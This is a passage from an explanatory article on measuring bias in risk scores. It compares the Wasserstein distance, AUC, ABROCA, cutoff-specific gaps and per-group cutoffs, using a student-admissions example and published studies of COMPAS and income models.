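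| 0.35 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 0.45 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 0.55 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 0.65 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0% | 25 points |

Plotting the gap against the cutoff shows the gap at every cutoff. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) plots the ratio of the groups' selection rates and their error rates in the same way. It notes that one can require either the final decisions or the scores to be independent of the group. Here a cutoff of 0.65 admits the same share of both groups, but their scores still differ.

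To summarise the plot in one number, one can average the size of the gap over all cutoffs. If P_A(c) and P_B(c) are the shares of each group above cutoff c, and scores run from 0 to 1, this average is

W = ∫₀¹ |P_A(c) − P_B(c)| dc.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which is the smallest average distance group B's scores would have to move to match group A's. In the example, each student in group B has to move up by 0.2, so W is 0.2, or an average gap of 20 percentage points. Holland's vertical and horizontal distances are two ways of measuring this same area between the two groups' curves.

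W equals the gap between the averages here because group A's pass rate is never lower than the other group's at any cutoff. In general, W is at least as large as that gap. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which four members of one group score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but W is 0.16. At a cutoff of 0.45, 20% of the first group and 100% of the second pass.

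This can happen when developers try to make software fairer. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on American employment data and penalised it for any difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages became almost equal, but the distributions still differed, so a cutoff could still produce a gap between the groups. *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) instead penalises the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions when training models to predict loan defaults, so the penalty reflects differences across the whole range of scores.

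W depends on the scale. Cubing every score in the student example leaves the students in the same order but reduces W from 0.20 to 0.17. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, by Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, warns that a company could hide a gap by stretching the parts of the scale where it is small. The paper's standardised version weights each cutoff by how many people score there:

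W_S = ∫ |P_A(c) − P_B(c)| f(c) dc,

where f is the distribution of all scores. In the example W_S is about 0.22, and stretching the scale doesn't change it.

### ROC curves and the bias they miss

Another common approach compares how well the scores separate students who finish from those who drop out. At each cutoff, the true positive rate is the share of finishers who would get in, and the false positive rate is the share of dropouts who would get in. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen finisher outscores a randomly chosen dropout, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.75 in both groups.

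Two different curves can have the same area if they cross. If the students in one group, from highest score to lowest, finish, drop out, drop out and finish, and those in the other drop out, finish, finish and drop out, both AUCs are 0.5. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, adds up the distance between the curves regardless of which is higher:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx,

where x is the false positive rate. For those two crossing curves, ABROCA is 0.5.

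For groups A and B in the table, however, ABROCA is 0, because finishers and dropouts appear in the same order in both. With a cutoff of 0.45, a college would admit both finishers and one dropout from group A, but only one of the finishers and no dropouts from group B. ABROCA doesn't reflect this difference because it compares the groups' ROC curves at the same false positive rate, not the same cutoff. In effect, it compares group A at a cutoff of 0.65 with group B at 0.45, whereas a college with one admission rule would use the same cutoff for both.

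ABROCA can even favour the group with lower scores. If the group B student who scored 0.4 had finished and the one who scored 0.3 had dropped out, the software would have ranked group B perfectly. ABROCA would rise to 0.25 in group B's favour, even though group B's students would still score 0.2 lower.

Becker and colleagues found both problems in real data. They studied COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, and models that use census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table compares Black with white defendants and women with men. Its last two columns give the average gap over all cutoffs, with more weight on cutoffs where more people's scores fall. A favourable outcome means not reoffending or earning more than $50,000.

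| Scores | ABROCA | Gap among people with a favourable outcome | Gap among people with an unfavourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.016 | 16.1 points | 15.4 points |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.050 | 10.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Income, same model without sex as an input | 0.051 | 6.9 points | 12.1 points |
| Income, XGBoost | 0.033 | 5.7 points | 14.3 points |

For COMPAS, ABROCA was small and not statistically significant. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were on average 16 percentage points less likely to get a favourable rating. In the income data, the ROC curves favoured women, but women were less likely to clear the cutoff than men with the same outcome. Removing sex from the logistic regression narrowed both gaps but left ABROCA almost unchanged.

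The paper also proves that if both gaps are zero at every cutoff, ABROCA must be zero, but a zero ABROCA does not guarantee that the gaps are zero. A cross-ROC comparison, which compares one group's finishers with the other group's dropouts, can detect some gaps that ABROCA misses. In the student example, group A's finishers always outscore group B's dropouts, while group B's finishers outscore group A's dropouts only 62.5% of the time. However, the cross-ROC comparison can also miss gaps when the score separates outcomes very well. If all dropouts score below 0.3, and finishers score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, every ROC curve is perfect, yet a cutoff of 0.7 rejects all the finishers in the second group and none in the first.

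A gap in error rates still doesn't prove that a score is biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that error rates usually differ between groups whenever their distributions of risk differ. Becker and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended. They prefer the word "disparity" to "unfairness" because some disparities have legitimate explanations.

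ABROCA can also be too high, because random differences between two curves always add to the area between them. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated groups whose true ROC curves were identical. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000, and unequal group sizes or rare outcomes raised it further. The six models tested on 195 Portuguese students had values from 0.023 to 0.089, which chance alone could produce. W also ignores the direction of differences, so it has the same problem in small samples.

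### The cutoff that people face

A low average gap can't rule out severe harm at the cutoff in use, because an 80-point gap over a tenth of the scale adds only 8 points to the average. In the example from Han and colleagues, the average gap is 16 percentage points but the gap at 0.45 is 80, and a student turned down at 0.45 gains nothing from the lack of a gap at 0.65. Likewise, groups passed on the averaged impact ratios for hiring software but failed at the company's real cutoff.

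*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows how this affects the AUC. Two models score ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B 0.72, but a lender with money for three loans should prefer B, because its top three applicants all repay, while one of A's top three defaults. A's AUC is higher because it ranks people better near the bottom of the list, where the order doesn't affect who gets a loan.

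Comparing two groups' AUCs adds another problem. The AUC gives most weight to cutoffs where many of the group's own members score, so each group's AUC averages over different cutoffs. Baranovski recommends comparing groups under the decision rule actually in use, or under a range of plausible rules if nobody knows it yet. For each group, one calculates

J(c) = true positive rate at c − false positive rate at c.

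This gets the cutoff right but loses information by subtracting one rate from the other. In the student example, at a cutoff of 0.45, the college would turn away one of group B's two finishers and admit one of group A's two dropouts, yet J is 0.5 for both groups (100% minus 50% in group A, and 50% minus 0% in group B). Reporting the two rates separately shows the difference.

The best argument for comparing whole distributions is that cutoffs change. Han and colleagues note that colleges have different numbers of places and applicants each year, and Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that lenders change their cutoffs with the product and the economy. Some scores are used without a cutoff, such as those used to set the interest rate on a loan.

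Even so, an evaluator can often narrow the range. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a method that chooses a single cutoff for everyone by weighing missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups. The method never selects more people than there are resources for, and in more than 80% of the settings they tried, this limit alone determined the cutoff. A college that knows how many places it has can therefore estimate its cutoff in advance. If it expects a cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6, it can average the gap over that range only, which gives 37.5 percentage points, almost twice the average over the whole scale.

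### A separate cutoff for each group

Another remedy is to keep the scores and give each group its own cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.55 for group A and 0.35 for group B, the college would admit one finisher and one dropout from each group, so both error rates would be the same across groups.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) explains why this is possible with a fixed number of places. Lowering a group's cutoff never reduces the share of its qualifying members who get a place, so one can lower the cutoff for one group and raise it for the other until these shares match, without changing the total number of places. The researchers chose cutoffs using earlier cases and tested them on later ones, which is a fairer test than reusing the same data. They report a negligible loss of accuracy.

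Using separate cutoffs to equalise one error rate doesn't necessarily equalise the other. It does in the student example because the groups' ROC curves are identical. Where the score is less accurate for one group, as the police algorithm was for Black faces, separate cutoffs can't remove the difference in accuracy.

The law often forbids separate cutoffs for groups defined by race or sex. American law bans them in hiring, and Singh and colleagues cite similar restrictions on lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. There is also an ethical objection that separate cutoffs hold people to different standards. Under the cutoffs above, a group A student with a score of 0.5 would be turned away while a group B student with 0.4 got in.

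That objection is convincing if a score of 0.5 means the same chance of finishing in both groups. It is weak here because the software underrated group B by 0.2, and the separate cutoffs correct for that. So the college needs evidence of how students with the same score do in each group, not just a gap in admissions.

Separate cutoffs that admit equal shares of each group can also stop doing so when the college becomes more or less selective. Suppose scores are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. Cutoffs of 0 for group A and −0.5 for group B admit half of each group. If the college raises both cutoffs by 1, it admits 16% of group A and 25% of group B. Chen and Wu (2020) warn of the same problem in models trained to be fair at one cutoff, and propose making the groups'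 distributions of risk alike instead (*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*).

*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) does this by adjusting the scores after training, moving both groups towards a distribution between the two. In the student example, everyone in group A would lose 0.1 and everyone in group B would gain 0.1. Both groups would then have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and equal admission rates at any cutoff. Moving the scores only halfway would halve W. Adjusting the scores solves the problem of changing cutoffs but not the legal one, because the college would still treat two students with the same original score differently according to their group.

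### What an evaluator can report

Anyone with the scores can publish a histogram for each group, or at least the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, along with the group's size. Readers can then see whether one group scores lower across the whole range or only has more very low scores. Where only score bands are available, as with many American school tests, readers can estimate the gap from the percentage of each group in each band.

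A table of results should include the cutoff in use and a few on either side, chosen before looking at the gaps. For each cutoff, it should give the number of people in each group who pass, so that readers can calculate differences and ratios. If true outcomes are known, it should also give false positives and false negatives separately. If it includes an average gap over cutoffs, it should also show which group is favoured at which cutoffs. In one of the tests by Becker and colleagues, removing sex from a credit model changed a gap that was almost entirely against women into one mostly in their favour. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance, but its size alone would not have shown that the direction had changed.

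Margins of error matter as much as the gaps. With 500 people in each group and pass rates near 50%, the margin on a pass-rate gap is about 6 percentage points either way. For ABROCA, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) recommends shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a larger value than the real data. This test needed about 1,000 cases, split evenly between the groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in AUC. Even 2,000 cases were too few to detect a difference of 0.05 that reliably, or a difference of 0.1 when 90% of the cases came from one group.

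Small errors in a fitted score can change whether people near the cutoff pass, so these cases need a separate check. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* suggests that future methods could replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth approximation. Until then, an evaluator can count how many people in each group score within one typical measurement error of the cutoff, then recalculate the gap with the cutoff moved up and down by that amount. Retraining the model on several random samples of the data would also show how many people near the cutoff pass with one version of the model and fail with another.
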